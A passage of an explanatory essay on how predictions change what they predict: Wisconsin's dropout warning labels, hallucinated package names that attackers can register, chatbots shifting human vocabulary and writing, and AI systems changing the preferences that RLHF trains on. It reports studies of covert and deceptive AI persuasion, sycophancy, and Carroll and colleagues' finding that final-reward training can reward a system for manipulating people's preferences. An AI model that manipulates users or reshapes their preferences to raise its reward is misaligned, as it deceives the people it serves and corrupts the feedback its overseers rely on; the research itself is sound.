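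The definition is narrower than the general theory because it assumes that the model doesn't change the features. A risk score may affect whether a student graduates, but it can't change the student's past test scores. The definition therefore leaves out borrowers who rearrange their finances to get a better score from a credit model. It also leaves out the small road, where one driver's travel time depends on what the app showed everyone else. Soundslice fits only loosely because no single conversation led to the importer, so the prediction would have to be ChatGPT's usual answer to the question.

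Two made-up cases show how differently acting on a prediction can affect the outcome. A bank charges a higher interest rate to anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 12%, and a school tutors every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 70%. The table shows what happens to one borrower and one student.

| Outcome | Prediction | Response | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
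| Borrower defaults | 12% or less | Normal rate | 10% |
| Borrower defaults | Above 12% | Higher rate | 16% |
| Student graduates | Below 70% | Tutoring | 75% |
| Student graduates | 70% or more | No tutoring | 65% |

A prediction of either 10% or 16% comes true for the borrower because the bank uses it to set the interest rate, which changes the risk. If the bank has always predicted 16% for people like this, it will never learn from its records that they would have been safer customers at the normal rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could predict the risk separately for each interest rate, reporting 10% at the normal rate and 16% at the higher one. Neither number would then change with the bank's decision. But to learn both numbers, the bank needs to have lent to similar people at both rates.

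No prediction for the student comes true. If the model predicts 65%, the school provides tutoring and the chance rises to 75%. If it predicts 75%, the school does nothing and the chance stays at 65%. Grunberg and Modigliani's result that some public forecast will come true doesn't apply here, because the school's response changes abruptly at the cutoff.

Kim and Perdomo write that accuracy can be "a paradoxical notion" in such cases, because successful help makes a correct warning look wrong. They distinguish forecasting, which aims to match the outcome, from steering, which aims for a good outcome whether or not the prediction matches it. A model optimized only for steering would predict less than 70% for this student and for every other student whom tutoring would help. If the school could tutor only a few of them, it could no longer use those predictions to choose among them.

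To learn how the outcome depends on the prediction, Kim and Perdomo assume data with randomly assigned predictions. Few schools would agree to assign risk labels at random. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for detecting outcome performativity, but in Wisconsin the system's design provided a substitute for random labels.

### Did Wisconsin's predictions change graduation?

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which started in 2012, estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that a student with a score of 60 resembles earlier students, 60% of whom graduated on time. If a school acts on a student's score and its help works, the score should turn out too low for that student.

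*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used the records of about 215,000 students to examine whether labels from the state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) affected graduation. DEWS ranked students well. Nearly 97% of those with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. But these rates don't show whether the labels changed anything, because the high-risk students might have graduated at the same rate without DEWS, or at a much lower one.

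They therefore compared students on either side of a cutoff, a method economists call a *regression discontinuity design*. DEWS gave each score a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and labelled a student high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5. A student with a total of 78.4 was labelled high risk and one with 78.6 moderate risk. Because such students were otherwise nearly alike, a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cutoff would come from the label and whatever the school did in response.

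If the labels worked as intended, the students just below the cutoff should have graduated more often. The estimates point that way:

| Change of label | Change in graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit and with none. An increase of 4.8 points would be large, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The 75% interval for the effect of the high-risk label, 0.8 to 8.7 points, excludes zero, but that is weak evidence. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also tested whether DEWS scores helped to predict graduation beyond the features that went into them. That test could not rule out no effect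 either.

DEWS scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, and most of the gap was probably ordinary model error. Among White students who graduated at a rate of 80%, the typical score was about 35, and among non-White students with the same graduation rate it was about 60. An evaluator could easily have attributed the gap to schools helping many of the flagged students graduate. But an effect of around 5 points explains little of it, unless help worked much better for students far below the cutoff, whom the comparison doesn't cover.

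One likely reason for the weak result is that a score doesn't help anyone until a school acts on it. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) makes this point about predictions of student performance in general, which need to be followed by an action such as tutoring or financial support. The Wisconsin department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, published a guide and organized training. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it never prescribed what schools should do about a score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. A label might have led to months of tutoring in one school and to nothing in another. The study estimates the label's average effect over all these responses, so it doesn't show whether tutoring works.

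Earlier experiments with other early warning systems also found little effect. In a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, schools that received a system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. A second trial in 41 schools had similar results after two years. Both trials were too short to measure graduation.

If DEWS did work, its effects would eventually have appeared in its own training data. The department trained a new model each year on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, was trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and DEWS had already scored some of them. Any student who graduated because of extra help would have counted as evidence that similar students were at low risk, so later models could have stopped flagging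 those similar students.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused DEWS in October 2023. It told school districts in a letter that it wanted to explore data tools that met the current needs of schools and students.

### What makes the effect strong or weak

An output has to reach people before it can change anything. Fybish and Susnjak describe a related concept, *performative power*, which measures how much a firm can influence people's behaviour. ChatGPT had enough of it to fill Soundslice's logs, because it gave many users the same false answer. Most invented package names reach far fewer people. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest rate of invention in Churilov's study, produced 605 different invented names but mentioned them only 1,098 times in total, so an attacker who registered one at random could expect few victims. The 104 names that all five models invented came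 up more often, about 26 times each in 200,000 answers. An attacker who registered one of those could reach customers of four AI companies at once.

People also have to trust the output enough to act on it. The new Soundslice users believed ChatGPT's claim about a feature that the site had never mentioned. In Wisconsin, staff in about a third of districts did not log in to see the scores even once a year. Others may have looked at the scores but relied on their own judgement. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a warning that decision-makers may ignore predictions built around social preferences that conflict with their own.

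Some outputs are much easier to act on than others. Anyone with an email address can register a package for free, and Churilov estimates that finding the invented names costs about $1,160 in model fees. Helping a student graduate may take years of staff time that schools have to divert from other work. Suppose tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by 10 percentage points, but a school can provide it to only half of the students labeled high-risk. The label then raises those students' graduation rate by 5 points on average, which is about the same as the Wisconsin estimate, and a study the size of the Wisconsin one could not reliably distinguish that effect from zero.

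Finally, an output is more likely to come true if someone gains from making it true. Soundslice gained a feature that its new users wanted, and an attacker who registers an invented package may gain access to other people's computers. Hardly anyone gains from writing a paper to match an invented reference. But an output can also come true when everyone involved loses. A default hurts both the bank and the borrower, yet the bank still charges the higher rate to protect itself against that loss.

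## How model text changes the language it is judged against

ChatGPT's claim about Soundslice came true because the company decided to act on it, but model text can also change what counts as correct without anyone deciding that it should. A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, so its target is the distribution of words that people would use next. If people who read a lot of model text begin to write and talk like it, that distribution moves closer to the model's output.

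New text from the web can also change simply because models write some of it. When a manager posts a report drafted by ChatGPT, the report adds words ChatGPT tends to overuse, even if the manager talks exactly as before. A developer who could filter out all model-written text would remove this effect, but the remaining text would still reflect any change in how people themselves use language.

Speech helps to separate the two, because people rarely read a chatbot's answer aloud in conversation. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied unscripted podcasts because speakers at academic talks often use scripts that a model may have written, which makes talks less reliable evidence.

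### The rise and fall of "delve"

The largest study of this kind is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), who have since extended it to podcasts from as late as April 2026. To find the words that ChatGPT favours, they had GPT models polish, improve or clarify human-written texts, and compared how many texts contained each word before and after. In abstracts of scientific preprints, GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" also scored highly.

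They then looked for these words in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and 824,634 podcast episodes. They selected the episodes from a set of 1.4 million, keeping those in which at least two people took turns and a classifier labeled the speech spontaneous. They had trained the classifier on human ratings of hesitations, filler words and similar features.

"Delve" might have become more common even without ChatGPT. To estimate how common it would have been, Yakura and colleagues built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other words whose use had followed nearly the same course over the previous six years. They left out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because a speaker who switches from "explore" to "delve" also changes the count for "explore". They also used only words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid.

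The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below the synthetic control.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All topics | +9% | −35% |

The 95% confidence interval for the rise of "delve" in science and technology podcasts runs from 22% to 63%. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 other words, none departed from its control as sharply. The academic talks showed a similar rise. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues also found that words such as "significant" became more common in both the papers and the talks at machine learning conferences. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts,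 13 of them clearly so, and only 2 clearly declined.

The later fall of "delve" in speech is harder to explain. It began around mid-2024, when people were joking about the word as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI was replacing GPT-3.5 with models that used it less. Less exposure could explain a return to the word's old level, but its use fell below that. GPT-5 uses "delve" slightly less than human writers do, which might also have reduced its use in speech, but words that early models underused had shown no matching decline in speech. It seems more likely that people avoided the word deliberately. If so, the feedback was positive at first and negative later, and a model that had accurately learned how people talked in early 2024 would sound wrong two years later.

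Yakura and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary directly by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot consistently used one randomly chosen word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" and "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

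The experiment establishes cause, but only for everyday synonyms and over a few minutes. The podcast data cover years but can't show whether a given speaker picked up a word from ChatGPT, a colleague's ChatGPT-assisted emails or another podcast. The estimate would also be off if ChatGPT had changed the use of the words in the synthetic control. And because the study counts episodes that contain a word, a host who mocks "delve" counts as using it. Ordinary language change is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, because the rise was concentrated in the words GPT models favour and didn't appear in tests that treated earlier dates as ChatGPT's release.

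### News in 34 languages

The evidence for written text covers many more languages, but the cause is less clear. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its continuations with the real second halves. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of 100,000 model continuations and in 16 of the real ones. The model overused verbs with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese.

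Juzek then measured how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in the news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while the frequency of comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. The change ranged from an 89% increase in Romanian to a 33% decrease in Persian.

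An article by a journalist who has started using "emphasize" looks the same in these data as one that ChatGPT wrote. The mix of news sites may also have changed, and Juzek couldn't check this because the corpus contains shuffled sentences with no record of their sources. Some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before 2022.

These shifts are fast for a language but small compared with the gap between the model and human writers. The 20 English words rose by 25.5% overall. If "emphasize" rose by that much, it would appear in about 20 of 100,000 human continuations instead of 16, which is less than a thousandth of the way to the model's 5,180. Human usage has barely moved toward the model's, so the model's overuse of the word is still an error by current standards.

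### When the model does the writing

An assistant can have a much larger effect on a text than on its user's habits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers had three language models revise the same drafts using the same comments, to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

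The students mostly made small changes, each in a different direction. The models made larger changes and pushed the essays the same way, towards formal, impersonal prose more favourable to self-driving cars. They cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions, and by 31% to 56% even when the instructions allowed only minimal edits. One student had concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

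In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use a language model. Participants who let the model write much of their essay were 69% more likely to take no side than those without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write, which could explain part of the difference. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as everyone else, so a developer who measured only satisfaction would have missed the problem.

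Models can also change the standard for other people's writing when they review it. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. According to an AI-text detector, each paper had one review by a person and one by a model. The human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the models were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. If more reviews come from models, authors will have less reason to write clearly, even if human readers care about clarity as much as ever.

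Abdulhai and colleagues argue that an assistant should aim for the text its user would have written with enough time and effort. The essays from 2021 let them observe this target. Someone who learns to write today may learn partly from model text, so even their unaided revision could depend on which models' output they have read.

### A model of many writers

What happens to a whole population of writers if they keep using these assistants? Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe a writer's style as a distribution over words and constructions. Let p be a writer's current style, r the style that the writer prefers, and q the style of the model's output. In each round the writer moves part of the way towards a compromise between r and q:

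new p = (1 − α)p + α[(1 − λ)r + λq]

α is the speed of adaptation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the writer's conformity. If q moves by one unit and stays there, p eventually moves by λ, so λ plays the same role as the feedback strength β in the coin example.

Thejaswi and colleagues consider three arrangements:

- Everyone uses the same model, and q never changes.
- Everyone uses the same model, and its developer retrains it on their writing: new q = κq + (1 − κ) × (average of the writers' new styles).
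- Each writer has a personalized model, which learns partly from that writer and partly from everyone: new q = κq + (1 − κ)[ρ × (the writer's new style) + (1 − ρ) × (average of all the new styles)].

The number κ is the share of the old model's style that survives an update (Thejaswi and colleagues call it β), and ρ is the degree of personalization.

They measure diversity as the average *Jensen–Shannon divergence* over all pairs of writers. For two styles p and p′ this is

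JS(p, p′) = H((p + p′)/2) − [H(p) + H(p′)]/2

where H is entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. The result tells how much a single word reveals, on average, about which of the two people wrote it. It is 0 bits if their styles are identical and 1 bit if they have no words in common.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between "delve" and "explore". Ana prefers "delve" 20% of the time and Ben 60%, while the model starts at 90%. Both have λ = 1/2. With a fixed model and α = 1/2, Ana's use of "delve" rises from 20% to 37.5%, then 46.3%, and approaches 55%. The table shows the long-run result of each arrangement.

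| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Model | Diversity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 60% | – | 0.125 |
| Shared, fixed | 55% | 75% | 90% | 0.032 |
| Shared, retrained | 30% | 50% | 40% | 0.030 |
| Personalized, ρ = 1/2 | 26.7% | 53.3% | 33.3% for Ana, 46.7% for Ben | 0.054 |
| Personalized, ρ = 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% for Ana, 60% for Ben | 0.125 |

With either shared model, the gap between two equally conformist writers shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size, in this case from 40 points to 20. Retraining changes the writers' final styles but not the gap between them. The two diversity figures differ slightly because the Jensen–Shannon measure also depends on where the styles lie. With personalized models the factor is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ), which is larger whenever ρ and λ are above zero. Some diversity therefore remains under every arrangement if writers prefer different styles and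 give those preferences some weight. If everyone fully adopts the style of a fixed shared model, diversity disappears.

When writers differ in how much they conform to a shared model, retraining leaves the model closer to those who resist it. If Ben ignored the model completely, the model would settle at 46.7% instead of 40%. In Thejaswi and colleagues' simulations, where conformity varied, retraining a shared model led to less diversity than leaving it fixed.

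The example also shows a problem with testing a model against current human writing. With the fixed model, Ana and Ben's average use of "delve" rises from 40% to 65%, so the model's error appears to shrink from 50 points to 25 although the model hasn't changed. With the retrained model, the average returns to 40% and the error disappears, so word counts would look normal even though Ana and Ben now write more alike.

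The rise of "delve" in podcasts and "emphasize" in the news doesn't show that people's styles are converging, because those studies measured how common the words were, not how much speakers or writers differed from one another. Juzek says in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that he worries about homogenization but that the evidence isn't there yet.

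Thejaswi et al.'s model leaves out colleagues, books and every other influence on style apart from the language model, and nobody has estimated λ for real writers. It also can't reproduce the later history of "delve", because its writers either move towards the language model's style or ignore it. People who avoid a word because it sounds like ChatGPT would need a negative λ.

### Error or new usage?

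Suppose a model overused "meticulous" in 2023, and people later come to use the word as often as the model did. One could say that the model was early. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a language to a codebook that a community maintains together, and counts language models among the community's current members. Nothing outside the community fixes how often people should say "meticulous". If speakers have adopted a usage, a model that still follows the frequencies of 2021 is out of date. The linguists the Reuters Institute interviewed think that models are mostly speeding up changes that had already begun, which makes the new usage look less foreign.

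One reason to call the overuse of typical AI words an error is how it arose. Juzek and Ward, whose experiments the Reuters Institute describes, recruited people to rate model outputs, much as AI companies do, and found that the raters preferred texts with these words. Training on such ratings could turn a mild preference among a small group of raters into a habit that reaches hundreds of millions of users. Schneier and Palmer (2026), in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, add that the training data leave out most of the language people produce, which is ordinary conversation. If later adoption excused the overuse, a company with enough users could make almost any quirk of its model correct by waiting for people to adopt it.

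Specifying the date of the judgement settles part of this dispute, as it did for Soundslice. The overuse was an error in 2023, but the same frequency could be correct later. There is less reason to count a usage as the new convention if it lasts only while a model promotes it than if people keep it up on their own. People did not keep up "delve", but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have so far stayed above their expected levels in podcasts, even though GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that earlier models did.

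A new convention can be correct and still leave people worse off. Thejaswi and colleagues model writers who choose how much to conform (λ) by weighing the benefit *b* of sounding like the norm, the penalty *c* for departing from their preferred style, and the value θ of being distinguishable from others. The version they solve exactly assumes that each writer's quirks are unrelated to everyone else's. If *b* = 2 and *c* = θ = 1, each writer chooses λ = 1/2, although all would be better off if nobody conformed. This happens because each writer ignores how moving towards the norm makes everyone else less distinctive. If being distinguishable has no value (θ = 0), the same convergence is useful standardization. That assumption may be close to true for the wording of a safety manual, but hardly for fiction.

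The grammar correction that changed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars is still wrong, even if a community changes what a word means or how formal an essay should sound, because what the student was trying to say in 2021 stays the same.

Judges can also come to dislike a model's typical words. Juzek and Ward's raters generally liked typical AI words, but they tended not to prefer texts with "delve" or "nuanced", possibly because both had become known as signs of ChatGPT. An essay from 2019 that uses "delve" might now get a lower mark than it would have then.

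## How models change the preferences they are trained to satisfy

The preferences of raters like Juzek and Ward's matter because AI companies use them to train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If using chatbots changes which answers people prefer, it also changes the target of this training.

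### Why a rater might switch

Suppose a rater compares two answers about whether to rinse raw chicken before cooking it. Answer A is chatty and recommends rinsing. Answer B is brief and advises against it. On Monday she prefers A. She then uses a chatbot all week, and on Friday she prefers B. There are at least four possible explanations:

- She learned a fact. The chatbot told her that rinsing splashes bacteria around the kitchen.
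- She acquired a taste. After a week of short answers, she finds chatty ones tiresome.
- The chatbot manipulated her. It frightened her with a story about a deadly outbreak that never happened.
- She only gave a different label. She was tired on Monday, or B happened to come first on Friday, and her views are the same as before.

In each case the developer sees only that B has replaced A. If the rater learned a fact, her first label was a mistake and the second should replace it. If her taste changed, both labels were right when she gave them. If the second label results from manipulation, it shouldn't count, even though B is the better advice. If only the label changed and her preference didn't, the developer should ask her again.

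*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. People can't always tell which has happened to them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that was told to argue for or against it and allowed to lie. The model shifted belief substantially in both directions, and participants found it more informative when it argued for the conspiracy.

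A later correction reversed that effect, which suggests a test for doubtful labels. The developer could tell the rater which of the chatbot's claims were false and then ask her again. If she changed her answer because she learned about bacteria, she will probably keep the new one, but if she changed it because a made-up outbreak frightened her, she may go back to the old one.

### Labels that change on their own

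A developer also needs to know how often people change their answers when no AI is trying to influence them. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. They repeated six of the comparisons. People gave a different answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify their rule over time by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others changed their answers without any clear pattern.

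Random changes in raters' answers can look like a model's influence. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A, and a week later each has a 10% chance of giving the opposite label. About 8 raters switch away from A and 2 switch to it, so its support falls to 74. A company that had released a chatbot that week might conclude that the chatbot had turned people against A. To tell whether it had, the company would need a comparison group that had not used the chatbot.

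Raters can also defend choices they never made. In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people picked the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. On some trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and many praised the answer they had turned down. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. It means that a sensible explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. The 91% is not an error rate for ordinary labels, because the experimenter made the swaps and annotation platforms don't normally do that.

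Wu then reversed some of the labels used to train two reward models. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while halving the larger model's gap took 33%. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether a rater has a preference at all before combining it with others'. They suggest repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases.

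None of these three studies shows that an AI changed anyone's preferences. They show how unstable the labels are to begin with.

### Experiments on attitudes

In other experiments, AI did change people's answers. Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. Some may simply have deferred to the AI without seeing the faces any differently.

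Writing aids can change opinions as well as labels. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased toward one answer were twice as likely to support that answer in their text as people who wrote without AI, and more likely to hold that opinion afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and standardized testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't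 accept the suggested text.

Even a rejected suggestion can change someone's mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on logs of 1,291 writing sessions, offers a possible reason. Writers with an opinionated assistant spend less effort searching their memory for ideas and more on judging the ones the AI presents. Someone who rejects a suggestion has still spent that time thinking about the AI's idea instead of one of their own.

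Conversation with a model can also change people's views, often more than a written message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults who talked with GPT-4o about a political issue shifted their views 41% more than those who read a message it had written. The effect can be limited to one issue. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that two chatbots moved people's preferences on defence spending in opposite directions but made no detectable difference to their views on spending for schools, crime prevention or the environment.

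Models may also change people's moral judgements, though the evidence is weaker. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young people through the University of Hong Kong. The participants rated, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later.

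However, the chatbot pushed every rating above 5 down and every rating below 5 up. Ratings near the ends of a scale tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer again, just as answer A lost support in the example of the 100 raters. Ratings in the control scenarios averaged near the middle at the start, so drift from the two ends would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but a larger study with the direction of argument chosen at random would be more convincing.

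Most of the other effects fade, at different speeds:

| Study | Follow-up | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Teng and colleagues | Two weeks | All of it |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) | September 2026 | 14% |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), social media test | Three weeks | 60% |

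*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and made sure the conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot did not try to change anyone's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to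 argue against the user's view of the policy whenever the subject came up naturally.

Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as far.

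One reason for the difference is that 40% of the stealth group never came across the topic, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because people whose earlier conversations had more openings for the topic heard more arguments and were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. They also hurt the chatbot's provider, since people in the stealth group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

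This is good evidence against the idea that a company could easily change its users' politics with one hidden instruction. It is less informative about unintended influence that occurs in every conversation, such as users coming to like the chatbot more.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in people's preferences after they talked to an AI. In two experiments, 944 people spent five minutes telling either an AI or another participant about an emotional experience. The researchers instructed the AI to be supportive but did not ask it to win people over. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

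Most of that gap came from the people who had talked to a person. Beforehand, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had preferred an AI, so the AI group barely changed overall, while many in the human group came to prefer a human. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences moved from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a similar effect from a three-week study of chatbots that flatter their users.

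A change in users' preferences affects training only if the developer collects labels from those users or from raters who use chatbots themselves. In that case, people who have come to like agreeable chatbots will tend to reward agreeable answers.

### Whose preferences should count?

If a chatbot changes what somebody wants, a developer could judge it by the old preferences or the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this choice, starting from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. In this model, a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′), where the reward function R never changes.

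Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state h, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges things. (They call it θ.) The system's action can change this as well, so the model needs the probability

T(s′, h′ | s, h, a)

that the world moves to s′ and the person to h′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_h(s, a, s′). They call this a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. The system's goal is still to maximize the sum of the rewards, but someone now has to decide which h to use in calculating them.

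In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing, which has a reward of 0. Bob would rather not see the content and gives it a reward of −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original views. In the case considered here, the system shows Bob the content in each of two periods.

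| Who gives the rewards | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −200 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| Bob as he is when each period begins | −100 | +100 | 0 |

The original Bob considers this much worse than doing nothing, but the later Bob considers it the best the system could have done. If each period is judged by Bob's preferences at the time, the two policies tie, and adding a third period would make showing the content the better one. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change irreversibly from one set of preferences to another. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average reward afterward is higher than the best the system could achieve without it.

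The numbers in the table can't show whether the earlier or the later Bob is right. If the conspiracy content were piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves, the numbers would be the same, but many people would side with the later Bob.

### Eight answers, each with a flaw

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give such a system:

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions |
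|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end |
| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had at each moment without the system |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has declared correct |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system |
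| Myopic reward | By the person's current preferences, looking only one step ahead |
| ParetoUD | No set of preferences the person could come to have may rate the result worse than having no system; among such policies, choose one that can't be improved by one set without a loss by another |

Real-time and final reward both score the system by preferences it can change, so both can give it an incentive to change them. Under final reward, the system earns the most by showing Bob the content, even if there is only one period. Carroll and colleagues liken recommendation systems that maximize clicks over time to real-time reward. They liken standard RLHF to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

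Initial reward seems to avoid this problem, but it can trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the system is rewarded for keeping him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Initial reward can also push people away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system is rewarded for talking him into poetry and keeping him there, however miserable he becomes. The same is true under natural shifts reward, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone. Privileged reward works only if somebody can identify the right preferences, and it could also lead the system to push Derek into poetry if that person chose his ambition as the preference to satisfy.

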